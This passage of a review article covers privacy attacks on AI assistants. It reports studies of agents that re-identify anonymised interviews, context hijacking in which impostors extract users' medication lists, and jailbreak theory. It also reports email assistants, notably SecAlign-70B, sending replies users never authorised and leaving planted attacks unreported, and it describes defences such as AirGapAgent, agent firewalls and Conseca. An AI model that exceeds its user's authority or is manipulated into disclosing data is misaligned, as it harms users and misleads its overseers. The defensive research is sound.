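| Synthetic notes, differential privacy at ε = 1,024 | 10% | 42% | 2.23 |
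| Synthetic notes, differential privacy at ε = 3 | 8% | 41% | 2.04 |
| Notes deleted | – | 44% | – |

Microsoft's commercial tool removed names, addresses and dates, as designed, but left symptoms, medical history, social habits and test results. From these, the search program found the right record 79% of the time, compared with 92% for untouched notes. On WildChat, the adversary could still infer 74% of the information after the tool had run.

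An adversary who knew the three facts but had no records could already infer about 20% of the information in a MedQA note, so not all of the 74% came from the sanitised notes. The measure also counts every clinical detail as a leak, including test results that a medical researcher would want to keep, and Xin and colleagues accept that it is less suitable for judging tools designed only to remove identifiers. The patients in MedQA are exam cases, not real people. But the test could understate the danger, because a better search might link more records.

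The two rewriting methods that left less than half of the information inferable depend on a list of things to look for. The method that works in rounds targets eight attributes, such as age, income and place of birth, so it can miss a rare symptom that identifies someone just as well.

With synthetic versions, 48% of the information in the MedQA notes could still be inferred, compared with only 17% for the WildChat conversations. The tests differed because the researchers treated each MedQA exam question and its answer as public and gave both to the model that wrote the synthetic note. The synthetic patient therefore often resembled the original. In one example, a 23-year-old woman who hears voices became a 21-year-old woman who hears voices. Some of this similarity probably comes from the exam question rather than the private note, though the questions and answers contained only about 13%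 of the information in the notes.

### Private notes that were less useful than none

Training the model with differential privacy protected the notes much better. The adversary could infer only 10% of the information at ε = 1,024 and 8% at ε = 3. The formal guarantee at ε = 1,024 is practically meaningless, because it allows probabilities to differ by a factor with 445 digits. The protection measured at that setting therefore came from how private training affected this particular model, and is not guaranteed to hold elsewhere.

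The private notes also did not help a language model answer exam questions, even though the model that wrote them had been given the correct answers. The model taking the exam answered 42% of the questions correctly with private notes written at ε = 1,024, 44% with no notes and 69% with the original notes. Text quality fell by 36%, from 3.48 to 2.23. One note written at ε = 3 describes the patient's physical examination as entirely normal, then reports tenderness throughout the back and limbs.

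Synthetic versions of WildChat conversations had a similar problem. Xin and colleagues checked whether they covered tasks such as coding and translation in the same proportions as the real conversations. At ε = 3, the proportions were further from the real ones than if every task had been equally common.

These results come from applying one training method to GPT-2, a small model. Xin and colleagues expect that newer methods may do better, and they do not regard the loss of quality as inherent to differential privacy.

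### Why word-matching scores hide the leakage

Many earlier evaluations would have missed most of this leakage because they compared words rather than meanings. A common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing for gaps. When Xin and colleagues used it both to search for the right record and to score the leak, the unaltered MedQA notes got a privacy score of 0.71, compared with 0.15 when the comparison was by meaning.

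The untouched notes scored so well because word matching often picked the wrong record when the adversary's facts were reworded, and the test counted these failed searches as protection. With a better word-based search, the notes' score fell to 0.28.

Even with the better search, comparing words gave misleading scores for paraphrased notes. "The lungs sounded normal" and "a chest examination found no problems" share almost no words but tell a reader much the same thing. Notes that a model had sanitised and paraphrased scored 0.66 when compared by words but only 0.33 when compared by meaning.

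Counting the identifiers that remain is no better. Microsoft's tool scored 0.99 on MedQA by that measure, but the measure relied on the tool's own detector to find identifiers and excluded all other information in the notes.

The scores for meaning depend on a language model's judgement, so three of the paper's authors rated 580 claims without seeing the model's ratings. Their ratings had a correlation above 0.9 with the model's, compared with about 0.8 for ROUGE.

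### Agents that search the web

The adversary in that study already knew something about a particular person. In newer tests, the attacker starts with only an anonymised text and has an AI agent search the web to find out who it is about.

In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) created 822 artificial interviews about people's work. Each used public facts about a real person who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to a web page, so Wen and Li could check whether an agent had named the right person. They tested 15 configurations of models and settings, and the best five named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Three models that anyone can download identified 15% to 28% of the people without searching, from what they had learned in training.

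To test defences, the researchers used 143 interviews in which at least one agent had already identified the person. Masking names and other identifiers with Presidio lowered the agents' average success rate from 75.1% to 62.0%. At least one agent still succeeded on 85.3% of the interviews. A job description, a project and a time period can together identify someone even without names.

Replacing personal details with plausible false ones worked better, reducing average success to 34.2%, but it made the interviews inaccurate. Some agents detected the contradictions but treated them as transcription errors. Instructing the agents not to identify anyone reduced success to 21.6%, but an attacker would leave that instruction out. In 37% of the cases where an agent withheld the name under this instruction, the name had already appeared in its search results.

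These rates would be lower for the general population, because everyone in the test had chosen to have a public presence online. Wen and Li also examined 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had released in anonymised form. They could verify a match for only 43 (3.4%). Nobody has published the interviewees' identities, so the researchers could not tell how many matches they had missed.

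In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) tried to protect 53 of these real interviews, all of which an agent had already linked to a specific person or a small group. Their method, AURA, has a model search the web for details that could identify the interviewee, then masks those details and fills the gaps with less specific ones. The table gives the range across three attacking models, and the share of facts about the interviewees and their views that a reader could still recover.

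| Treatment | Interviewees identified, out of 53 | Useful information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| A model rewrites once, with a short instruction | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| A model guesses attributes and rewrites repeatedly | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA | 0 to 7 | 72.0% to 76.1% |
| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 10 per token | 0 | 0.0% |
| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 140 per token | 4 to 10 | 59.3% |

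AURA did better than the older rewriting method on both counts, so sanitisation can still improve. But the sample is small, and the interviewees never confirmed their identities. AURA also offers no formal guarantee, so a stronger agent might identify people these three could not.

Some researchers are more optimistic about medical text. *The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, 2026) describes tests of fifteen detectors on clinical documents and concludes, with qualifications, that replacing identifiers has become "very safe" when a hospital combines enough detectors. This may be compatible with the interview results, since a patient's blood pressure is much less likely to be on the web than a professional's projects.

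### The impostor already knows the user's name

In all of these tests, the adversary already has a text and tries to infer the identity or other information behind it. In context hijacking, the attacker asks the assistant for the text itself and usually knows whose data it is, since a restaurant, for example, needs the guest's name to take a booking. Removing the user's name from the medication list would therefore not protect the user, because the list itself is the secret.

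A developer could also mask the drug names, but then the doctor's office would receive a list of placeholders. If the names stay readable, an impostor who claims to work at the doctor's office can ask for them. To restore the names only for the doctor, the developer would need a way to tell whether the request was genuine, as with randomised prompts.

More general wording doesn't solve this either. "Takes medication for a heart condition" is too vague for a doctor checking for dangerous drug combinations, but reveals far more than a restaurant should know. An assistant may also infer what the sanitised text was meant to hide. When Huang and colleagues removed the names of conditions from users' stored histories, the assistant's replies revealed the conditions almost as often as before.

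Developers of privacy tools have mostly considered a different adversary. Ganesh and colleagues reviewed 31 papers, selected from 228, on protecting the text that users send to language models, along with 11 publicly available tools. They assume that the user's device or company is trustworthy, and that the adversary is the model's provider or someone intercepting the connection. They explicitly exclude jailbreaks and do not consider a third party who lies to an assistant, so their review provides no direct evidence of how well these tools would resist hijacking.

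Within that scope, they conclude that sanitisation cannot withstand a determined adversary, because the remaining text contains too many clues. They also criticise developers for presenting their methods too broadly. More than three quarters of the papers propose protection for any use of a language model, and more than half do not discuss when it would fail. All 11 tools are meant for general use. Four use sanitisation, five run the model on the user's own computer, and two rely on cryptography or protected hardware.

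Running the model locally keeps the data from the provider, but a restaurant can still use a false story to mislead a local assistant that writes to it. One of the four sanitising tools is advertised as a "privacy firewall" for ChatGPT, and a user could easily assume that it also protects against the people an assistant talks to.

### Tasks that do not need the true values

Sanitisation works well when the recipient can do the job without the true values. For example, a company can use a language model to summarise applicants' skills and job titles from their CVs without giving it their phone numbers. If the company masks the numbers first, only placeholders reach the provider and the stored logs. The company can restore the numbers afterwards for staff who already have the CVs. Masking would also have made exposures like DeepSeek's open database less harmful, although the chats would still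 have revealed a lot.

Ganesh and colleagues consider sanitisation suitable for their invented user who wants help with personal emails, because it is fast, barely affects the answers and gives enough protection when the stakes are low. They advise against it for the company with confidential reports, and also for the marathon runner who fears targeted advertising, because a training plan can reveal a person's interests without naming them.

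Sanitisation can even stop some attacks on assistants. In Radware's test, the user wanted to know about the process for new employees, which ChatGPT could explain without anyone's name or home address. If a program had masked these details before ChatGPT read the inbox, the attacker's server would have received only placeholders, provided that no software restored the true values on the way out. But the same masking would have made it harder for ChatGPT to send an employee a parcel.

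## Safety training, jailbreaks and the email assistant

An assistant that can see real names and addresses has to decide when to share them. Developers mostly try to improve that decision through safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or ignore planted instructions. OpenAI says this training stops most of the attempts it knows of to make ChatGPT send out secrets. But the training only makes bad answers rarer. The model can still give them, and even if it has learned to ignore planted instructions, it may misjudge what its user has authorised.

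### What safety training changes

A language model first learns to continue all kinds of text, including scam letters and private correspondence. Developers then train it further on responses rated by people or other models, which makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. This training adjusts the same parameters that produce all of the model's text, and there is no separate store of bad answers that a developer could delete.

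In one common method, KL-regularised reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good responses but penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The best possible result of this training has a known formula. For a given prompt, the trained model gives response *y* with a probability proportional to

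*p*₀(*y*) · e^(*r*(*y*)/λ)

- *p*₀(*y*) is the probability that the original model would give that response.
- *r*(*y*) is the reward for the response.
- λ sets how strongly the developer penalises departures from the original model.

Since e raised to any power is greater than zero, every response the original model could give keeps some probability. Suppose the original model grants an improper request 20% of the time and refuses otherwise, and the reward for refusing is higher by 5λ. Training then divides the odds of granting the request by e⁵, or about 148, so the model still grants it 0.17% of the time, or about once in 600 requests.

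The same training is much less effective when the wording of a request already makes the improper answer likely. A model that would have given that answer 99% of the time before training still gives it 40% of the time afterwards. Developers can reward the model more for refusing such requests, but only if they anticipate them.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) works out the most reward any method can gain for a given departure from the original model. In its tests on safety and summarisation, a simple method came close to that limit. The method, best-of-N, generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, so it gives an improper answer only if all the responses are improper. With four responses, that happens 0.16% of the time if each has a 20% chance of being improper, and 96% of the time if each has a 99% chance.

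The theoretical limit also assumes that the reward measures exactly what the developer wants. If the reward only measures whether the model ignored a planted command, even perfect training will not teach the model to check whether the user authorised a disclosure.

### Two explanations of jailbreaks from 2023

People began jailbreaking ChatGPT soon after its release in late 2022. *Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023) gave two reasons why safety training had not prevented this.

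Researchers call one weakness of safety training "competing objectives". Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to avoid harm, and they penalise it for refusing harmless requests. An attacker can exploit the conflict by making the pressure to comply stronger than the pressure to refuse.

The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its abilities from an enormous range of text, whereas safety training uses far fewer examples and covers fewer situations. The model may therefore understand and answer a kind of request that it never learned to refuse. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for this explanation. In its experiments, attacks that a model could resist separately got past its defences when combined.

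*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that ChatGPT could be made to reveal memorised training data despite its alignment training.

Competing objectives explain only part of context hijacking. When an assistant treats a restaurant's medical story as doubtful, finishing the errand may conflict with protecting the user. But if it accepts the story, there is no conflict, because sharing the medication list seems both helpful and proper. Mismatched generalisation is a better explanation, because safety training that consists mostly of dangerous questions and crude commands includes few polite office emails that misstate who approved what.

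### A theorem about long prompts

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf and colleagues (2023) asked whether more training of this kind could ever be enough. They proved, within a simplified mathematical framework and under several assumptions, that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt will bring it out, and that longer prompts are more likely to succeed.

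- The model's output can be described as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part, and the bad part has a weight α greater than zero.
- The bad part keeps behaving badly whatever the prompt contains.
- The two parts produce different enough text that each sentence typical of the bad part adds, on average, at least a fixed amount of evidence β that the bad part is responsible.
- The attacker can make the prompt as long as necessary.

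By Bayes' rule, each such sentence in the prompt multiplies the odds in favour of the bad part by about e^β, so the two parts have equal weight after about ln(1/α)/β sentences. If β is 1 and α, the bad part's starting weight, is one in a million, this takes about 14 sentences. If training makes the bad part a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs only about seven more.

The theorem shows that such prompts exist, but gives no practical way to find them, and a real model may not divide neatly into two parts. The theorem also does not cover controls outside the model, such as software that blocks a transfer. Wolf and colleagues conclude that training that weakens a behaviour without removing it completely is not safe against hostile prompts. Complete removal is at least a sensible aim when the behaviour is giving out a dangerous recipe, but not when it is sharing a medication list, because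 the assistant has to send that list to the user's doctor.

### 4,200 pairs of emails

Jailbreak tests usually measure whether a model will do something it should never do. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian instead tested whether an email assistant would send a reply, which is right only if the user has permitted it.

A language model wrote 4,200 pairs of professional emails on subjects such as contracts, expenses and recruitment. The two emails in each pair differ in a single clause. One version claims that the assistant already has authority to reply, for example because of a company policy or an earlier agreement. The other contains a neutral request, and sometimes mentions that an automatic reply would be acceptable. Neither version contains typical injection wording, such as an instruction to disregard earlier instructions. Both mention an assistant or automatic replies, so those words do not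 reveal which version contains the false claim.

The assistant received each email under two different requests from its user. In one example, the user first says they are going into meetings and only want a summary of what is pending in their legal emails. In the second request, the user wants the assistant to review the same emails and confirm that finished contracts have arrived. Whichever version of the email it gets, the assistant should never reply when asked for a summary and always reply when asked for confirmations, so it has to decide based on the user's request.

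The test counts any email the assistant sends, even a harmless acknowledgement, so its results measure how often an assistant exceeds its authority, not how often it leaks private data.

### Two filters near chance

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian first ran all 8,400 emails through two filters from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, which score how likely a text is to be an attack. They measured the filters by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a filter scores a randomly chosen email with a claim of authority higher than a randomly chosen neutral one. A perfect filter has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5.

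Prompt Guard scored 0.43, so it rated the neutral email as more suspicious slightly more often than the one with the false claim. Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59. With scores this close to 0.5, setting either filter strictly enough to block most of the false claims would also block most of the neutral emails.

This was a hard test for the filters, because the emails were deliberately written without the wording that such filters detect. The filters also received only the email, not the user's request. The result does not show how well they catch ordinary injections, and Google's improved classifier did stop the attacks that SafeBreach had reported.

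### More replies after training against injection

The researchers then tested an assistant running on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and another running on SecAlign-70B, a version of the same model with additional training to resist prompt injection. That training used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The table shows how often each assistant sent a reply.

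| Email and user's request | Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign-70B | Correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral email, reply not authorised | 49.8% | 85.1% | 0% |
| Claim of authority, reply not authorised | 54.0% | 88.2% | 0% |
| Neutral email, reply authorised | 97.3% | 99.7% | About 100% |
| Claim of authority, reply authorised | 97.7% | 99.8% | About 100% |

The training made unauthorised replies much more common. For emails that claimed authority, Llama's reply rate was 44 percentage points higher when the user had authorised a reply than when the user had not. For SecAlign, the trained version, the difference was only 12 points, because it replied to nearly every email, largely regardless of what the user had asked for.

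The false claims raised the rate of unauthorised replies by only about four percentage points for Llama and three for SecAlign, compared with the neutral emails. Most of the failures would have happened without any lie, because the assistants answered emails they were only supposed to summarise. The 88.2% is therefore good evidence that this assistant exceeded its task, but it does not reliably measure how persuasive an invented approval is.

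The developer's instructions probably contributed to the unauthorised replies. They allowed the assistant to send emails when appropriate, and told it to send them directly, without writing a draft or asking the user. They defined "appropriate" by the user's instructions, policies the assistant could be certain about, and common norms of communication. Confirming receipt of a colleague's document is arguably normal courtesy, even if the user only asked for a summary. A model had written the emails for a stricter assistant, one instructed to do only what the user explicitly requested. Both assistants might have sent fewer unauthorised replies under that instruction.

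### Recognising a command and judging permission

SecAlign is meant to stop a model from obeying commands hidden in outside text. In training examples of this kind, the right response is always to ignore the planted command and carry on with the user's task. A model can get every example right by learning what planted commands look like and where they appear. It never has to compare a claim in an email with what the user said, because the right response is the same whether or not they match.

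The paired emails require that comparison. A statement that the assistant may reply contains no command, and the right response to it depends on what the user asked for. A model that has learned only to recognise suspicious wording has nothing to detect in it.

This explains why the training might not help, but not why it made things worse. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tentatively suggest two explanations. The training may have taught SecAlign to suppress its response to certain patterns of wording, or it may have been based on the simpler assumption that an assistant should never act on outside content, which conflicted with the conditional permission in the developer's instructions. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the results, since a model that had learned never to act on outside content should have sent fewer replies. Another possibility is that the training made SecAlign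 more likely to follow all the developer's instructions, including the one to send emails directly. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers propose training models on pairs of situations that look alike but differ in what the user has authorised. A model could then get a high reward only by taking the authorisation into account. This would address the mistake both assistants made, though it would not give a model the facts it needs to check whether an approval is real.

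### Planted attacks that went unreported

An assistant can also protect its user by reporting a suspicious email so that the user or the company can respond. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this with 4,300 injections that people wrote for LLMail-Inject, a public contest. They embedded the injections in harmless emails, and the assistants had to summarise the emails and flag anything suspicious.

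Neither assistant sent an email in response to the injections. But Llama flagged 89.8% of them and left about 440 unreported, while SecAlign flagged only 54.6% and left about 1,950 unreported. The training may have taught SecAlign to ignore planted text so thoroughly that it often didn't mention the text, even when the user had asked for warnings.

A user whose assistant silently ignores an attack is safe from it but does not learn that somebody tried. The contest emails could not show any benefit from SecAlign's training, because ordinary Llama already resisted all of them. Harder emails might have shown that the trained version is better at resisting attacks.

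### What one trained model can show

SecAlign is one training method applied to one model, which Meta released in 2024. Its results show that training against injection can worsen an assistant's judgement about permission, but not that it usually does, or that the methods of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google have the same effect. To find out, researchers would have to compare several models before and after different kinds of training, under more than one set of developer's instructions. Outsiders cannot easily do this with commercial models, because companies seldom release the versions that precede safety training.

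Newer models can do much better. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on emails containing false claims, it sent unauthorised replies to only 0.67% of the unrevised ones. In one published example, it identified the claim of approval as coming from the sender, not the user.

Claude carried out more than nine tenths of the authorised requests in the researchers' separate test of delegated tasks, so reluctance to act probably does not explain its low rate alone. Better safety training, greater general ability or both could have contributed. The rate was also measured with fixed emails, and attackers who can revise their emails do far better.

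### Injection results for current models

Developers publish their own results in system cards, documents that describe a new model's training, abilities and safety tests. Recent results are much more favourable to safety training than the comparison of Llama and SecAlign.

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*), or about one failure in 10,000 and one in 35. Indirect injections arrive in outside material an agent processes, such as web pages or emails, so the lower score is more relevant to an assistant with access to an inbox. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern for an earlier model, with few failures in chat and more when the attack came through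 tools and outside content.

These scores are for the models OpenAI tested and may not hold for GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer model described in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). OpenAI also treats prompt injection and jailbreaking as separate problems. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one set of tests for jailbreaks, using both fixed prompts and multi-turn conversations, and another for prompt injection. A good jailbreak score is therefore not evidence that an assistant will resist a hostile email.

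Anthropic's current models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, share one underlying model, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. They differ only in their safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity, so any resistance to prompt injection the underlying model learned should apply to both. Anthropic tests the 5.2 models for prompt injection as part of its agent evaluations.

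Some of the evidence on Gemini 4 comes from PromptArmor, a security firm that tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and checks whether an attacker can steal data or tamper with systems. In *FrontierBreach*, the firm says its benchmark is the only one it knows of with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in presenting its attacks as unusually strong, but its statement also implies that Gemini 4 Carbon withstood every other benchmark the firm knew about.

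### Known attacks and repeated attempts

Injection scores from different companies are hard to compare because the companies test different things. VentureBeat compared the documents available in June 2026, which covered models older than the current ones.

| Model | Where the developer tested injection | Repeated attempts reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Tools, coding, computer use and web browsing | Yes, up to 200 |
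| GPT-5.5 | Connectors to outside services | No |
| Gemini 3.x | No published injection results | No |

OpenAI's test of GPT-5.5 used known attacks and produced a single score. Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.8 included 129 browsing environments and a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute, with separate results for one, ten and 100 attempts. VentureBeat reports that attacks hijacked Anthropic's browser agent at a rate of 31% before its safeguards engaged. A company's score can therefore depend heavily on whether it tested the model alone or the whole product, including protections such as Safe Url that are not part of the model's training.

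The number of attempts matters because an attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt had an independent 2.87% chance of success, based on GPT-6 Sol's indirect score, an attacker would have a 25% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 95% chance in 100. Real attempts are not independent, however. The 2.87% might come from a few attacks that work almost every time, in which case repeating the others would achieve little. Researchers can tell these possibilities apart using results for repeated attempts, but not from a single score.

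Familiar tests also become less informative as models improve. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest models already score close to the maximum on commonly used robustness tests. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red, a model that looks for new attacks, through self-play, in which AI systems improve by competing with each other. It uses the attacks GPT-Red finds to strengthen its models before release. This should widen the range of situations that safety training covers, which Wei and colleagues identified as too narrow in 2023.

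Whichever attacks a developer tests, the attack success rate does not show how often the assistant refuses a colleague whose approval is genuine, because it measures only responses to attacks.

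## Limiting what the assistant can see

Safety training is meant to improve the assistant's decisions about what to share, but the assistant can still see all of the user's data. Bagdasarian and colleagues proposed a defence, AirGapAgent, that withholds most of the data from the assistant. It selects the data a task needs before the outsider has said anything, so an outsider who later deceives the assistant can get little else.

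### Two models and an air gap

In networking, an air gap is a physical separation between two systems, so data moves between them only when a person carries it. AirGapAgent puts a similar gap between two language models.

1. The user sets a task. A model called the minimiser receives the task, the privacy directive and the user's profile, but never the outsider's messages. It decides field by field whether sharing would be appropriate, gives its reasons, and copies out the permitted fields.
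2. Another model talks to the third party. It works like the ordinary assistant in the restaurant-booking experiment, except that it has only the fields the minimiser copied out.
3. If the third party asks for anything else, the request can go to the user, who approves or refuses it.

With *U* for the user's data, *t* for the task and *q* for the third party's question, as before, the design is

*U*ₘᵢₙ = *M*(*t*, *U*)

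reply = *A*(*q*, *t*, *U*ₘᵢₙ)

Here *M* is the minimiser, *A* is the assistant that talks to the third party, and *U*ₘᵢₙ is the reduced data set. The question *q* appears only in the second line, so nothing the third party writes can change which data the minimiser selects.

Suppose *U* contains a name, a phone number, allergies and current medications. For booking a restaurant table, *U*ₘᵢₙ should contain the name, phone number and allergies. For preparing for a doctor's appointment, it should contain all four. A restaurant can still send a hijacking question *q\** that claims to come from a healthcare provider, but even if the assistant accepts the claim, it cannot disclose the medications because they are not in the *U*ₘᵢₙ for booking a table.

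An honest third party sometimes needs information the task did not suggest, as when a doctor asks about the user's lifestyle. The user can then approve that one field without exposing the rest of the profile. In the tests, the assistants answered without consulting anyone, so the scores do not measure how users would handle such requests.

### Protection and lost answers

Under hijacking, AirGapAgent running on Gemini Ultra protected 96.7% of the data it should have withheld, compared with 45.2% for the ordinary assistant. The table gives the results for all four models on the easier data set. The last column compares AirGapAgent's utility with that of the ordinary assistant when there is no attack.

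| Model | Privacy, plain question | Privacy, hijacked | Utility, plain question | Change in utility, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 97.2% | 96.7% | 88.7% | −10.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.6% | 92.0% | 65.5% | −8.6 |
| GPT-4 | 97.0% | 86.8% | 78.9% | −0.7 |
| Mistral Large | 95.7% | 90.9% | 83.2% | −3.9 |

GPT-4's privacy score fell by ten points under attack, even though its minimiser never saw the attacks. This was possible because a field counted as protected whenever the minimiser withheld it, so every failure involved a field that the minimiser had wrongly passed on. The assistant refused to reveal most of those fields when asked plainly, but revealed many of them when the question came with a pretext.

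Gemini Ultra's score of 96.7% probably overstates how well the design works, because the same model wrote the labels. Some of GPT-4's failures may be differences from Gemini Ultra's judgement of what a restaurant or a recruiter should know, rather than mistakes.

With limited access, the assistant sometimes lacks data it needs. Gemini Ultra's utility with no attack fell from 98.9% to 88.7%, so it failed on about one proper question in nine, compared with one in 90 before. In a real product, each of these failures would either interrupt the user or leave a task unfinished.

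### What the minimiser lets through

On the full data set, the minimiser held back 90% of the fields it should have withheld. It never wrongly passed on medications or social security numbers. It was much worse with details that seem harmless. It passed on the user's weekly hours of exercise in 60% of the cases where it should not have, and their age in 50%.

Privacy under hijacking on this data set was 93.2% when the assistant chose from a list of answers, but 84.2% when it wrote its own. Some of the extra failures did not reveal stored data, because the open-ended test accepted only refusals. For example, the minimiser always withheld the pet ownership field when it should have, yet the assistant scored only 30% on it. The assistant must have guessed, invented an answer or refused in words that the scoring did not recognise. Other guesses do leak private data, since an assistant that has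 someone's email address can often work out their name and gender.

AirGapAgent also depends on a precise description of the task. Bagdasarian and colleagues repeated the test without hijacking, but told the system only the broad domain of each errand, such as health care. Average privacy fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. For the flu vaccination it fell from 99.7% to 56.7%, probably because "health care" covers doctors, who need much more information than a pharmacist does. This is a serious weakness for everyday use, because an instruction such as "deal with my emails" is about as vague as "health care" and would give the minimiser little basis for leaving anything out.

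Even a perfect minimiser exposes the fields that the task needs. When the task is booking a doctor's appointment, the medication list is in *U*ₘᵢₙ, and an impostor who gets into that conversation can ask for it.

Asking the user can also fail, because a fraudster can tell the user the same story that would have fooled the assistant. Users may know that no restaurant needs their exercise hours, but a busy user might still approve a bad request, as with Safe Url's warnings.

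The design also assumes that the user's stored data is trustworthy. That assumption was safe for the invented profiles, but if *U* includes a real inbox, an attacker could email the user a false story, as in Radware's test of ChatGPT, and the minimiser would read it.

### Firewalls between agents

*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter modelled on AirGapAgent in the longer conversations of the *ConVerse* benchmark. Before each conversation about travel, a model judged whether each item of the user's data was relevant, then passed it on whole or blocked it. With GPT-5 as the assistant, 67.3% of attempts to extract private data still succeeded. Without any defence, the rate on a larger set of travel attacks was 88.51%.

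The filter probably did so much worse than in 2024 because the data were messier and the task was broader. The task description covered activities, restaurants, preferences and insurance, so a lot of data looked relevant. Emails and documents often contain a useful detail next to a private one, and a filter that can only pass or block the whole item exposes both when it lets the item through. The researchers tested their own adaptation of the filter, not the original system, and compared it with a defence they had developed themselves.

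That defence has two parts, called firewalls. One generalises the user's data before the assistant reads them. When the assistant plans a trip, it might learn that the user is an adult who will leave from the Paris area and has a food allergy, but not the user's age, home address or medications. A language model makes these changes using rules for the type of task. It receives neither the outsider's messages nor the assistant's query, so an outsider can't persuade it to reveal more.

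The other firewall restricts what the outsider can say. A language model converts each incoming message into a form with fixed fields, such as room type and price per night. An ordinary program then removes any field that is not on the form and any value of the wrong type. It also replaces names with labels, so a hotel whose name contained an instruction would reach the assistant as "hotel_3". In one test conversation, an outside agent asked for prescription details, supposedly to check medical compatibility. The form had no field for prescriptions, so the assistant never received the request.

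The table shows the share of privacy attacks that succeeded on travel planning, and how much of the required plan the assistant completed during those attacks.

| Model | Attacks succeeding, no firewalls | Attacks succeeding, both firewalls | Plan completed, no firewalls | Plan completed, both firewalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.51% | 7.77% | 96.58% | 95.63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.16% | 9.18% | 90.50% | 86.65% |
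| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.77% | 7.25% | 95.17% | 98.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.56% | 8.08% | 83.12% | 96.24% |

The four models' results differed widely without the firewalls but were within two points of each other with them, which suggests that the firewalls accounted for most of the protection. Results were somewhat worse across travel, insurance and home buying combined, where the success rate of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 72.89% to 16.77%.

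Limiting what GPT-5 could see was not enough by itself. With only the data firewall, which generalises the user's data, 29.33% of the travel attacks succeeded. With only the message firewall, which removes the pretext, 20.67% succeeded, even though the assistant could read all of the user's data. The message firewall therefore protected the data slightly better, and using both firewalls worked much better than using either alone.

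The same attacks succeeded 67.3% of the time against the simple filter and 5.5% of the time against the two firewalls. This comparison slightly favours the firewalls, because a model wrote their rules from recorded conversations involving the same two invented users. But when Abdelnabi and colleagues tested GPT-5 on two other users, attacks succeeded 9.09% of the time, so the overlap in users doesn't explain the gap.

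Almost all the remaining leaks came from rules that were too loose. A loose rule might let the assistant mention rock climbing and scuba diving when "high-risk adventure activities" would have been enough. None of these leaks came from an outsider persuading the system to ignore its rules. Several general details can still identify a person when combined, and the firewalls do not check for that.

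Each firewall adds one short call to a language model per turn, and the program that checks the form takes under a millisecond. Preparation takes more work, because every type of task needs its own form and rules. The forms in these tests had 112 to 217 fields. Writing such forms is feasible for booking hotels, where most of what people need to say fits into a form, but Abdelnabi and colleagues do not know how far the approach extends to open-ended work.

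The researchers also leave two threats out of scope. The first is an outsider entering false facts, such as an invented price, in valid fields. The form may even remove wording that would have made the assistant suspicious. The second is instructions planted in the user's stored data, so the firewalls are not a defence against Radware's email.

### Policies that limit actions

An assistant with access to email can also cause harm by sending data it legitimately needs to the wrong place. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) apply the idea behind AirGapAgent to actions. Their system, Conseca, lets the assistant read everything, including outsiders' messages, but limits what it can do.

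When the user sets a task, a separate language model writes a policy for it. This model receives the user's request and whatever else the developer considers trustworthy, such as the date, folder names and colleagues' addresses, but not the contents of emails or files. The policy lists which actions the assistant may take and under what conditions, with a human-readable reason for each. An ordinary program then checks every action the assistant proposes and blocks any that the policy does not allow, even if a persuasive email caused the assistant to propose it.

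In one example, a user called Alice asks the assistant to reply to urgent work emails. The policy allows emails from Alice to addresses at her company if the subject line contains "urgent", and forbids deleting anything. It would have blocked a message to an attacker's address outside the company. But it sets no limit on the body of the email, so the assistant could still send a colleague something private.

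Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks, such as backing up important files, with an assistant running on Gemini 1.5 Pro. They averaged the results over five trials.

| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked the inappropriate forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed policy that forbids only deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed policy that forbids all changes | 0.0 | Yes |
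| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

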